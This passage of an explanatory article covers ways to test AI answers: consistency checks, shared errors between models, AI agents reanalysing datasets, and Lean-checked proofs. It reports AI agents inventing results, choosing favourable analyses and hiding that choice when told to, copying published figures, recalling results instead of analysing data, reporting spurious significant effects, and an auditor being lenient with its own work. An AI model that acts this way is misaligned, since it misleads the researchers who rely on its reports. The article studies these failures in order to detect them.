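Inconsistency predicted inaccuracy overall, but by this measure only slightly better than a general knowledge test did. A second measure, which allows for sampling noise, gave stronger combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The simplest rules were the least dependable. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the tests for opposites and rewording. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer relationship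 among 15 newer models, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although the models' Brier scores differed very little.

These correlations help someone choose a forecaster. Whether a contradiction helps pick out the bad answers of one particular model is a different matter, which Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested on seven current models using problems with exact answers. In one problem, three newspapers report on whether a factory will close, and the reader has to judge from their records how reliable each one is. Potash asked for the chance of closure directly, and in separate conversations asked for the parts of the calculation. The correct figures are:

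| | Chance of this | Chance of closure in that case |
|---|---|---|
| The *Gazette* is a careful source | 25.8% | 11.4% |
| The *Gazette* is a careless source | 74.2% | 37.4% |

The overall chance of closure is the weighted average, 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. If a model's direct estimate differs from the weighted average of its component estimates, at least one of its estimates is wrong.

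Larger mismatches went with larger errors in every model (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). In the five models with enough large mismatches to compare, the direct answers were 2.6 to 4.8 times as far from the truth (in log-odds) when the mismatch was large as when it was small. Part of this is expected, since two very different estimates of the same number cannot both be close to it. Which estimate was more accurate varied by model. When the direct answer and the weighted average disagreed strongly, the weighted average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

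GPT-6.1 Sol was the most coherent model. Its direct answers differed from its own weighted averages by 1.5 percentage points on average, with large mismatches in only 2 of 130 comparisons. Even its consistent answers were typically off by the equivalent of about six points near 50%, and checking for contradictions could reveal very little of that error. Some of the error comes from problems that used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. All seven models also passed simple tests, such as whether the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 100%, so testers now need rules that link several judgments.

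Removing a contradiction does not necessarily remove the error behind it. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several ways of reconciling GPT-5.1's forecasts of real events, which still broke the laws of probability:

| Method | Contradictions removed | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Move the probabilities to the nearest consistent set | All | 2.8% better |
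| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without special training | All | 4.0% worse |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each forecast | 82–90% | 9.3% better |

Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement fell to 2.7%. The numbers alone are enough to detect an error, and the evidence behind them helps locate it.

### Facts that should fit together

The same approach can work for facts. If one of a model's answers puts a person in a post in 2012 and another gives that person's year of death as 2005, at least one answer is wrong. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used related facts for a somewhat different purpose. It tested whether a model is more likely to keep giving a correct answer under pressure when it also answers questions about related facts correctly.

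They collected 2,000 facts and wrote about eight related questions for each. One fact was that Marcelo Viana was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, and its related questions might cover his career. A fact's score is the share of samples in which the model answers the main question correctly, multiplied by the geometric mean of the same share for each related question. A model that always answers the main question correctly, but answers two related questions correctly 90% and 40% of the time, would score √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

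How often a model repeated an answer was a poor guide to whether it would keep giving that answer when challenged. A Qwen3 model answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 samples, but its accuracy fell to 34% when Xu and colleagues showed it messages in which other AI agents unanimously gave the same wrong answer. In their main experiments, they took facts that four models always got right and compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. Pressure from other agents lowered accuracy by 11% to 19% in the high-scoring group and by 23% to 29% in the low-scoring group.

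This is evidence about robustness, not truth. Calculating the score requires the correct answers, and the comparison included only facts the models already answered correctly. The high-scoring facts were also better known and easier, which could explain some of the difference. Because the related questions name the correct person, a model could answer them all correctly and still name someone else as vice-president without contradicting itself. A test that needs no answer key would have to start from the model's own answer and look for related answers that contradict it.

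### Proving that two models share an error

Contradictions can also give a minimum for the errors that two models share. Unlike the joint-error formula in the previous section, this method doesn't need an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues developed it and applied it to their 15 open models, which range from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their five datasets cover short factual statements, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text follows from another, and whether a film review is positive. For all except the misconceptions, they could automatically pair each claim with an opposite without knowing which was true.

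Each model judges the two claims separately. In one pair, the first claim is that 61 is smaller than 72, and the second is that it is larger. There are four possibilities:

| True claim ("smaller") | False claim ("larger") | What a tester sees without the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | A consistent verdict |
| Accepts | Accepts | A contradiction |
| Rejects | Accepts | A consistent verdict |
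| Rejects | Rejects | A contradiction |

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so they share 10 errors. In six of these 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. They have therefore both accepted whichever claim is false, so we know they share an error in each of the six pairs even if nobody can do the arithmetic.

In the other four pairs, both models reject the truth and accept the falsehood. The tester sees two models giving the same consistent verdict, just as when both are right. If "larger" had been the true claim in those pairs, the models' answers would look exactly the same and all of them would be correct. No further analysis of the verdicts can therefore find these four errors. The tester can conclude that the models share at least six errors, but not that they share ten. (Sometimes one model contradicts itself while the other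 gets the pair exactly backwards. That is a shared error too, but the tester cannot be sure of it.)

Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher minimum follows from the verdicts alone. The guaranteed maximum is much less useful, because it includes every pair in which both models accept the same claim. If they did so in 90 of the 100 pairs, they could share anywhere from 6 to 90 errors.

In the models' direct yes-or-no answers, contradictions revealed 71% to 98% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. But many of the models said yes too readily, and a model that accepts almost everything will accept both claims in a pair. Raising the threshold for a yes to correct for this lowered the share to between 30% and 78%. With the higher threshold, 8% to 37% of the pairs in which the models accepted the same claim were shared errors on the three harder datasets,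 but contradictions could guarantee only 2% to 11%.

### Why consistency training weakens the test

Gorbett and colleagues also read each model's verdict from its internal states, using small classifiers that they trained on labeled claims. One kind of classifier compares the average states for true and false claims, and the other uses logistic regression. They trained some of the classifiers on only one claim from each pair and others on both. The table shows what share of the jointly accepted false claims contradictions then revealed:

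| Dataset | Averages, one claim | Averages, both claims | Regression, one claim | Regression, both claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual statements | 81% | 77% | 98% | 48% |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 5% | 62% | 37% |
| Whether one text follows from another | 46% | 21% | 60% | 39% |
| Film reviews | 32% | 34% | 59% | 37% |

Training on both claims lowered the share in seven of the eight comparisons. A classifier trained on both learns to give them opposite verdicts, so it accepts both less often, but it can still accept the wrong one. For questions about a passage, the share of these errors in which both classifiers accepted the false claim and rejected the true one rose from 50% to 73% with the averaging method.

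The same thing can happen when developers train the model itself. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), training a model to avoid guaranteed betting losses removed its incoherence, but its accuracy on facts rose only from 83.2% to 84.8%. About 15% of its answers were still wrong, and that kind of contradiction could no longer reveal them. Training on majority votes similarly makes repetition useless as a test. Xu and colleagues trained a model to keep its answers when the surrounding text changed, and acknowledge that this could also make false beliefs harder to correct.

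A tester may still find some errors by checking rules the model wasn't trained to satisfy. Prompting nearly eliminated GPT-4's contradictions about opposites, but the model still violated Bayes' rule. Paleka and colleagues likewise found that adjusting forecasts to satisfy one rule did not reliably make them more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

### Finding the errors that remain

Contradictions miss some shared errors, and choosing different models does not reliably prevent those errors. As the previous section described, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation but hardly changed the share of false claims that both accepted. On the short factual statements, the least correlated pair jointly accepted 4.9% of the false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because the less correlated models were also less accurate.

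Reading the models' internal states instead of their direct answers reduced joint acceptance of false claims from 13.3% to 9.1%, after correction for the models' tendency to say yes. This improvement also came from higher accuracy, since the errors were at least as correlated as before.

Gorbett and colleagues then trained a detector to take the claims that both models accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. On new claims from the dataset it was trained on, its average AUROC was 0.82 with the averaging classifiers. On datasets it had not seen, the average fell to about 0.65 with either type of classifier, and the detector sometimes did worse than chance. For the short factual statements, the top-ranked tenth of the claims contained 78% of the shared errors when the detector had trained on similar statements, but 38% when it had trained only on the other datasets.

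The detector did at least as well reading only the better of the two models as it did reading both. A classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones did better still, with an AUROC of 0.90. But it too needed labeled claims from the same dataset, and these usually don't exist for a new kind of question.

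## Repeated analyses of the same data

Two people can analyze the same large dataset and get different answers without either making a mistake, because most empirical questions leave room for several reasonable methods. This makes empirical claims harder to test by re-derivation than a calculation such as 70 divided by 500, where different answers mean that at least one is wrong. Analysts may disagree because they used different methods, or agree because they chose the same method out of habit.

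The relapse table doesn't show choices like these. Suppose 40 of the 500 treated patients stopped taking the drug, and 20 of those 40 relapsed. Keeping them in the analysis gives the earlier 30% reduction. Leaving them out gives 50 relapses among 460 patients, or 10.9%, which is 46% below the control group's 20%. The 30% figure estimates the effect of prescribing the drug, while the 46% figure is an attempt to estimate the effect of taking it, although patients who stop may differ from those who continue.

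In a 2018 study, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for others. In a later study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The organizers cataloged the teams' choices in detail, but about 95% of the variation in results remained unexplained.

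### Many AI analysts

Studies with human teams take months or years to coordinate. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used AI agents instead. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It then cleaned the data, chose a statistical model and decided whether the results supported the hypothesis. There were three tasks:

| Data | Hypothesis |
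|---|---|
| The soccer data from 2018 | Referees give more red cards to players with darker skin |
| A randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers | AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer |
| US election surveys | People who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their political label more closely |

Bertran and colleagues used two Claude and two Qwen models from 2025 and gave each five personas, which were instructions describing the analyst's attitude. One persona was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one believed it. For the other two, the researchers told the agent to search for the technically defensible analysis that most favored the hypothesis, and in the stronger version they also told it not to mention this in its report.

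Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited every run by reading the full transcript, including the code. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The rest had problems such as invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity or missing measures of uncertainty. The auditor rejected 53% and 57% of the runs with the two confirmation-seeking personas, and 21% to 23% of the runs with the others.

The analyses that passed the audit still disagreed. On the question about TV news, their estimates fell on both sides of zero. Across the three tasks, runs with the most confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than runs with the most skeptical one. The audit narrowed this gap but did not close it. Merely telling an agent to believe or doubt the hypothesis had a modest effect.

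The audit may be unreliable because the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. With neutral instructions, it rejected 5% of its own runs and 19% to 29% of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but Jin and colleagues' experiments on self-checking suggest that it may also have been too lenient with its own work.

### Recall in place of analysis

In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents recalled published findings from their training data instead of analyzing the dataset. A recalled finding can match the original study perfectly, but it is not a re-derivation, because the agent would have given the same answer even if the data had supported the opposite conclusion. Treating it as a second result counts the original study twice. A blind protocol that removes the answer from the agent's files cannot prevent this, because the model has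 already learned the answer.

Recall can be very hard to rule out. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) acknowledges that its models had probably seen most of the papers they analyzed, along with published critiques of some of them, and that it has no test to distinguish recall from independent analysis.

One precaution against recall is to remove identifying details. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the data and code from 28 published studies. Both agents reproduced every result when they could see the titles and authors. Without them, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. Recall is only one possible reason for the difference. Codex also failed to get the code running on 16.7% of the anonymized tasks, and the titles and authors may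 have helped it run the code.

A tester can also alter the data, for example by swapping the labels for light and dark skin in the soccer dataset. An agent that still reports the published result did not get it from the data.

### Variation with and without a stated belief

Results can vary widely even when the instructions do not favor any conclusion. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models messy public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to write code to identify reappointments, calculate each department's yearly reappointment rate and test whether the rate was related to the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander made 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompt and temperature.

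The estimated relationship varied in size and direction, and runs with identical settings sometimes produced different results, even at temperature 0. Most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as in a human's analysis of the same data, so the changes in direction matter less than they might seem to. But a few runs would have led to a different conclusion. The estimates fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander attribute to small decisions about how to prepare the data. For example, the way a program sorts tied records determines which one counts as a person's first appointment.

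Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied how much a stated belief adds to this variation. They gave Claude Code agents one of two opposing beliefs about a research question and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and chose one to report. The study covered four questions, including the one about immigration and social policy, and used 20 agents for each belief.

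On immigration, the agents estimated how much welfare support changes with each one-point rise in the immigrant share. Agents with opposing beliefs differed in their estimates by an average of 2.0 percentage points. Human researchers with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, a gap of 0.8 points remained, which must have come from the agents' choices.

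The gap was close to zero in the first round of analyses. It grew as the agents decided what to try next and again when they chose which result to report. In a simple analysis, two agents with opposing beliefs saw nearly the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence for its belief, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and tried a model that adjusted for them. Either response could be reasonable, but only the pro-immigration agent had a motive to keep looking.

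Reviewing the final reports would not have revealed this pattern. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and a majority of a three-person panel of human experts agreed for 31 of 40 (78%). The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, much like readers of a published paper.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result from the same immigration surveys. They ran newer versions of Claude Code and Codex 20 times each, and a stated anti-immigration belief hardly changed the average estimate. The results may differ partly because they averaged all the estimates from each run, whereas Miao and colleagues had each agent select one. They also compared the belief with neutral instructions, which should produce a smaller gap than comparing two opposing beliefs. Neither study tests these explanations.

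An explicit request for support had a much larger effect, but mainly on the agents' conclusions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues told the agents to select the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis. The number of Claude Code's verdicts supporting it rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, although its estimates changed little. Codex's rose only from 3 to 5. With neutral instructions, Claude Code had quoted a rule fixed in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant, in half of its conclusions, but it did so in only two when asked for support. Anyone comparing analyses should therefore compare the estimates as well as the verdicts, and set the rule for reaching a verdict beforehand.

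### Reproducing a published finding

Researchers also use agents to check published findings. What a match shows depends on how much of the original method the agent receives:

| The agent receives | What a match supports | An error that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| The data and the original code | The code produces the published figures | A mistake in the code |
| The data and a description of the method | The described method leads to the result | A poor choice of method |
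| The data and the question | The conclusion holds under a method the agent chose | A fault in the data, or a habit the analysts share |

Current agents can usually reproduce published results when they have the original code. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues built SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. The tasks use results that people had already reproduced, except for ten that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1%. Much of the difference came from practical problems such as missing software and file paths that worked only on the original researcher's computer.

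Giving the agents the published paper raised these scores slightly but made the agents worse at recognizing the impossible tasks. Without the paper, both agents correctly reported every time that they could not reproduce the result. With it, Claude Code did so 63.3% of the time and Codex 90%, because they tended to copy the published figures instead.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers but withheld the code and results, so the agents had to write their own code. Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the estimates had the same sign as the published ones, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". The best agent's estimates fell within the published margin of error more than 80% of the time.

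The most common source of differences was an incomplete description in the paper. One paper omitted that its data coded Democrats as 200, and an agent that guessed 100 got the wrong result. But a language model assigned these causes, and human reviewers confirmed only 33 of the 49 they examined.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues varied how much information the agents received about one immigration study with 72 published estimates. Given only the methods, Claude Code matched the sign and statistical significance of 69% of the estimates and Codex matched 78%, but the agents almost never matched the exact figures. Given the code, both agents matched all the figures, except for one significance marker that the original paper had misprinted.

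A result can be reproduced exactly and still depend on one debatable choice. In Gao and Xiao's *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents reproduced the main estimates of all ten published papers they were given. Other agents then listed alternative methods, removed those they judged invalid and ran the rest, for a total of 1,755 analyses. The share of these that kept both the published direction and statistical significance ranged from 78% for one paper's main outcome to zero for two other papers. Gao and Xiao caution against treating a low share as a verdict on a paper, since researchers may disagree about which alternatives deserve weight.

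*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) supports that caution. Among 579 findings that had fully reproduced, AI analysts flagged 55 where a different analytical choice might matter. In 41 of those cases, only one analyst flagged the finding. Experts examined five proposed alternatives and judged two to be probably less defensible than the original method. The other three only slightly qualified the papers' conclusions.

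### How to read a disagreement

Plain error is the simplest explanation to check first. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tested agents on neuroscience data, found that most errors showed up as differences between repeated runs. Agents dropped data inconsistently or assumed what a variable meant without checking. In fewer than 1% of Bertran and colleagues' runs, the agent confused the direction of the hypothesis, for example reporting support when its estimate pointed the other way. The AI auditor missed some of these cases, but a simple program that compared the signs could correct them.

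If sound analyses disagree, the question may be underspecified, like the ambiguous programming specifications described earlier. Gao and Xiao asked 150 Claude Code agents whether trading volume in a large stock fund had risen between 2015 and 2024. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be true because a higher share price can raise the dollar volume even when fewer shares are traded.

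Sorting the results by method can reveal this kind of problem. Whether agents measured volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in their estimates. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but only about 0.1 to 0.3 points among agents that used the same measure, so specifying the measure in the question removes almost all of the disagreement.

An agent may leave the choice that matters out of its report, so Balaji and colleagues built software that extracts choices from the analysis code and flags those missing from the report.

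Some disagreement will remain when several methods suit the same question. Reporting the full range of results and the choices behind them is then better than taking a vote. In Gao and Xiao's study, most Claude agents measured volume in dollars, but 34 of 35 Codex agents counted shares, so a vote would mostly have reflected the habits of whichever agents took part.

Letting agents discuss their work does not solve this. Written reviews from other agents barely changed the spread of estimates. Showing agents the five top-rated reports sharply narrowed the spread among those that settled on the same kind of measure, but apparently because they imitated the reports. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

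Miao and colleagues propose the m-value to describe where one result falls within the full range. To calculate it, one collects many analyses that pass review, finds the share with a result at least as high as the reported one and the share with a result at least as low, and doubles the smaller share. If 2% of the analyses gave a result as high or higher, the m-value would be 0.04. Like a p-value, the m-value describes how unusual a result is, but it varies the method and keeps the data fixed instead of the reverse.

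For the immigration question, they collected 4,392 analyses, 71% of which gave a negative estimate. Of the analyses human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting, but it may also be because people use methods that agents rarely try. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that were absent from the agents' collection, and in Gao and Xiao's study, none of the 150 agents tried an approach that 58% of human teams had used. A low m-value is a good reason to examine an analysis, but it does not prove that anyone selected the analysis for its result.

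### Choosing which run to report

A test is weaker if a claim can pass because one of several re-derivations matched, and cheap agents make this problem much worse. Suppose an agent finds support for a true hypothesis in 50% of runs and for a false one in 10%, a likelihood ratio of 5. If the tester runs it 20 times and reports only a supportive run, 88% of false hypotheses will pass (1 − 0.9²⁰) and the ratio falls to 1.1. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, this would cost about $34. The reported run could be flawless, so readers couldn't detect the selection without knowing about the other 19.

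The same thing can happen within a single run, because an agent may try many analyses before reporting one. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero. A test chosen in advance would find a statistically significant effect about 5% of the time. When asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", the agents reported a significant effect in 54% to 98% of cases, with Claude Opus 5.5 lowest and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. Some agents tried to correct for running several tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

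Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that relies on resetting an agent and running it again. They rerun it on many random subsets of the data and record how often it chooses its original analysis. They then take this rate on the subsets where that analysis looks at least as significant as it originally did, and divide it by the rate across all subsets. A ratio of 1 means that the result did not influence the choice. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by this ratio gives the probability of a result at least as strong as the one reported, given that the agent selected the analysis.

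In a reanalysis of the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna had a ratio of 2.42, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search. At that ratio, a reported p-value of 0.03 would become 0.07 and no longer be significant at the usual threshold. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings down to about 5%.

The correction assumes that the researcher wrote the instructions without looking at the data and did not revise them in response to the results. Replaying the agent cannot account for a researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the most convenient answer. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data. Researchers should also fix the number of runs in advance and report them all, as they should for rewordings and re-derivations.

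## Re-derived and machine-checked results in mathematics

Mathematical claims leave less room for reasonable disagreement than claims about data. Mathematicians can also write a proof in a form a program can check step by step, so there is no need to count how many people or models agree with it.

### Five reductions and seven outside values

*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes Padhi's two months of work with Anthropic's Claude on problems that the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators posed. Claude produced the ideas, proofs and code. Padhi, whose mathematical training was one university course in multivariable calculus, chose the problems, ran the code and decided how to test the results. They solved five problems and made partial progress on two more.

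One of the two unfinished problems gives the clearest example of a good test. The problem is to count the orderings of the numbers 1 to n in which no number comes exactly two places before the number that is larger by two. For n = 4, six of the 24 orderings break this rule, including 1, 2, 3, 4, which leaves 18. Claude split the count into an easy part and a hard part, then reduced the hard part in five steps to something a computer could calculate.

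Each step agreed with the one before it, but if the first step misstates the problem, every later step can accurately restate the wrong problem. Agents working from a relapse table with swapped labels would agree with one another in the same way.

Padhi then ran a twenty-line script that compared the chain's final result with five values known from other sources and two more that had not been used to build it. All seven matched. For n = 8, for example, a simple formula gives 18,806 for the easy part and the chain gives −2,100 for the hard part. Subtracting the second from the first gives 20,906, which is also the result of going through all 40,320 orderings of eight numbers.

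The direct count uses none of the five steps, so a mistake in any of them would almost certainly have made the derived number differ from the count. A chain with a mistake in its first step could pass the internal comparisons about as often as a correct chain, so passing them could have a likelihood ratio near 1. But such a chain would hardly ever reach −2,100 by luck. The two unseen values also guard against someone who knows the right answers adjusting a derivation until it produces them.

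Matching a few values doesn't prove a formula. In the same project, Padhi and Claude found a pattern in the board game Chomp that followed the formula 2b − 3 for b = 2 to 6, giving 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The formula predicts 11 for b = 7, but the correct value is 12. People choose a formula like this because it fits the first few values, so those matches are weak evidence. By contrast, each step in the chain had an argument behind it, and the computer had also confirmed the steps symbolically.

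Padhi lists a sample of the project's errors and reports that comparison with an independently known quantity exposed all of them, while reading exposed none. Padhi's limited training probably explains part of this, and an expert might have noticed some of the errors, but others would have been hard for anyone to see. One estimate of a constant seemed to have settled at 0.5212860373, but a fresh calculation with more data gave 0.52128605909, and a second extrapolation method agreed.

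Padhi also ran tests that were supposed to fail. For another of the problems, one version of a formula left out an ingredient and disagreed with the direct counts in exactly the cases where that ingredient mattered, which confirmed that the comparison could detect the omission. The check was useful because Claude had written the code on both sides of most comparisons.

### How a proof checker works

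Direct counting cannot check most theorems, because they cover infinitely many cases. The proof checker Lean handles such theorems by working with symbols. A person or machine writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's language. Other software may fill in routine steps, but nobody has to trust that software, because it outputs a complete proof and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows a fixed rule.

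A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might define a number as even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. The proof starts with two even numbers, j + j and k + k, and rearranges their sum into (j + k) + (j + k), which has the required form. The kernel checks that the rules of addition permit the rearrangement. It needs to do this only once because j and k stand for any whole numbers, as Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026) explain in *ALPS*, a benchmark of hard algebra problems.

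If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and Lean's axioms. An invalid step fails the check even if many models share the misconception behind it, and a valid proof is equally good whether it comes from an unreliable model or a famous mathematician. False statements almost never pass, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is very large.

A false statement could still pass the check if the kernel had a bug or if someone added a false axiom. Lean also lets authors mark an unfinished step with a placeholder, and it then treats that step as proved. A careful check therefore lists every axiom and placeholder the proof relies on.

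A failed check is much less informative than a successful one, because the proof assistant's kernel also rejects incomplete proofs of true statements. Finding a proof is far harder than checking one. Xie and colleagues screened out the easier problems in their benchmark and ran eight configurations of leading automatic provers on the remaining 4,141. The provers solved 2.2% of these problems, and giving them twenty times as much computing time added only 0.6 percentage points.

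### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ arithmetic operations by the usual method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power that any method can approach for very large n. By 2024 researchers had lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.371, and many expected the exponent to be 2. In October and November 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated proofs that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Doubling n for very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by at least about 4.8, compared with 8 for the usual method.

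*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how researchers checked both halves of the result. The first half is that methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. OpenAI originally proved this for complex numbers without producing an explicit method. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives a self-contained proof that constructs one, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also presents an explicit algorithm. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result to every field, meaning any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

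These re-derivations were not blind, because Pass knew the answer and generalized one of OpenAI's constructions. That matters less for a proof than for a calculation from data, where someone who expects "30%" may choose the method that gives it. Knowing that the answer is 9/4 doesn't make an invalid step valid, and other people can test an explicit construction. A fault in the borrowed construction could still have survived if every reader had overlooked it.

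The second half is that no method, known or unknown, can do better than 9/4. Repeated proofs of the first half couldn't establish this. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam had shown that one kind of argument could not get below 9/4, but another kind might have. OpenAI's 111-page November paper ruled that out, and OpenAI also proved in Lean that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field.

On December 5, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported a fresh build of the 257,771-line Lean proof. Two kernels written in different programming languages accepted it. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders. Using a second kernel is a stronger check than rerunning the first, because both programs would need a bug that lets the same false proof through.

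Maier also reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error. None had a Lean proof. Lean's kernel catches this kind of mistake, which a reader can easily miss.

### A counterexample anyone can check

Some results are hard to find but need no long proof. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return the same number of results, each calculated by a polynomial. Suppose that such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place. The conjecture was that it never sends two distant points to the same place either. In July 2026 an AI system, Claude Fable, helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. It turns the numbers x, y and z into these three:

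- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this by substitution. For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The check also requires calculating the map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space around each point. The determinant is −2 everywhere, and because it is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different points.

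Terence Tao's blog, What's new, explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find this map. The determinant of a map this complicated could have had more than 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them had to cancel. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 for all three formulas. (The post gives the number of terms as 1,299, but its own expression works out to 1,329. The argument is unaffected.)

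Levent Alpöge announced the map on July 20, and others published Lean verifications the same day. By July 21, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had also verified it in Isabelle, a different proof checker (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). They confirmed the determinant and the three matching points, then extended the counterexample to every higher dimension.

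Checking the counterexample directly, like substituting a proposed solution into an equation, is a better test than asking another model to find one from scratch. The other model would probably fail, and its failure would reveal almost nothing about whether this counterexample is valid. A counterexample can also only disprove a conjecture. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open, and no number of failed searches would prove it.

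### When the formal statement is not the claim

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original claim in ordinary language. Suppose a model makes the false claim that there are positive whole numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ = c³, and leaves out the word "positive" when translating it into Lean. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the new statement has an easy proof, 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, and so would a second kernel. A user who sees only "verified in Lean" may then believe the original claim.

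*FaithformBench* (2026) calls this *silent correction*, where a false claim becomes a true formal statement. In *error induction*, a true claim becomes a false one. Other changes of meaning are *semantic drift*. Both adding and removing a condition can cause trouble:

| Claim | What the formal version changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ (false) | Drops "positive" | True, and Lean accepts a proof |
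| √(x²) = x for every real number x (false) | Adds "if x is at least 0" | True, and Lean accepts a proof |
| A continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum (true) | Drops "nonempty" | False, so no proof exists |

The last example comes from *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026). A compact set of numbers is bounded and includes its endpoints. An empty set counts as compact but has no point at which to reach a maximum. An error like this is usually noticed because nobody can complete the proof. The errors in the first two examples are more dangerous when testing a claim because they let it pass when it should fail. A pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning in some way.

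Formal proofs can go wrong in more ways in physics. *FormalScience* (2026) describes Lean proofs that replaced a quantum state, which is a vector, with a single complex number, or that assumed the physics instead of deriving it. Lean verified these proofs even though they did not make the argument the problem required.

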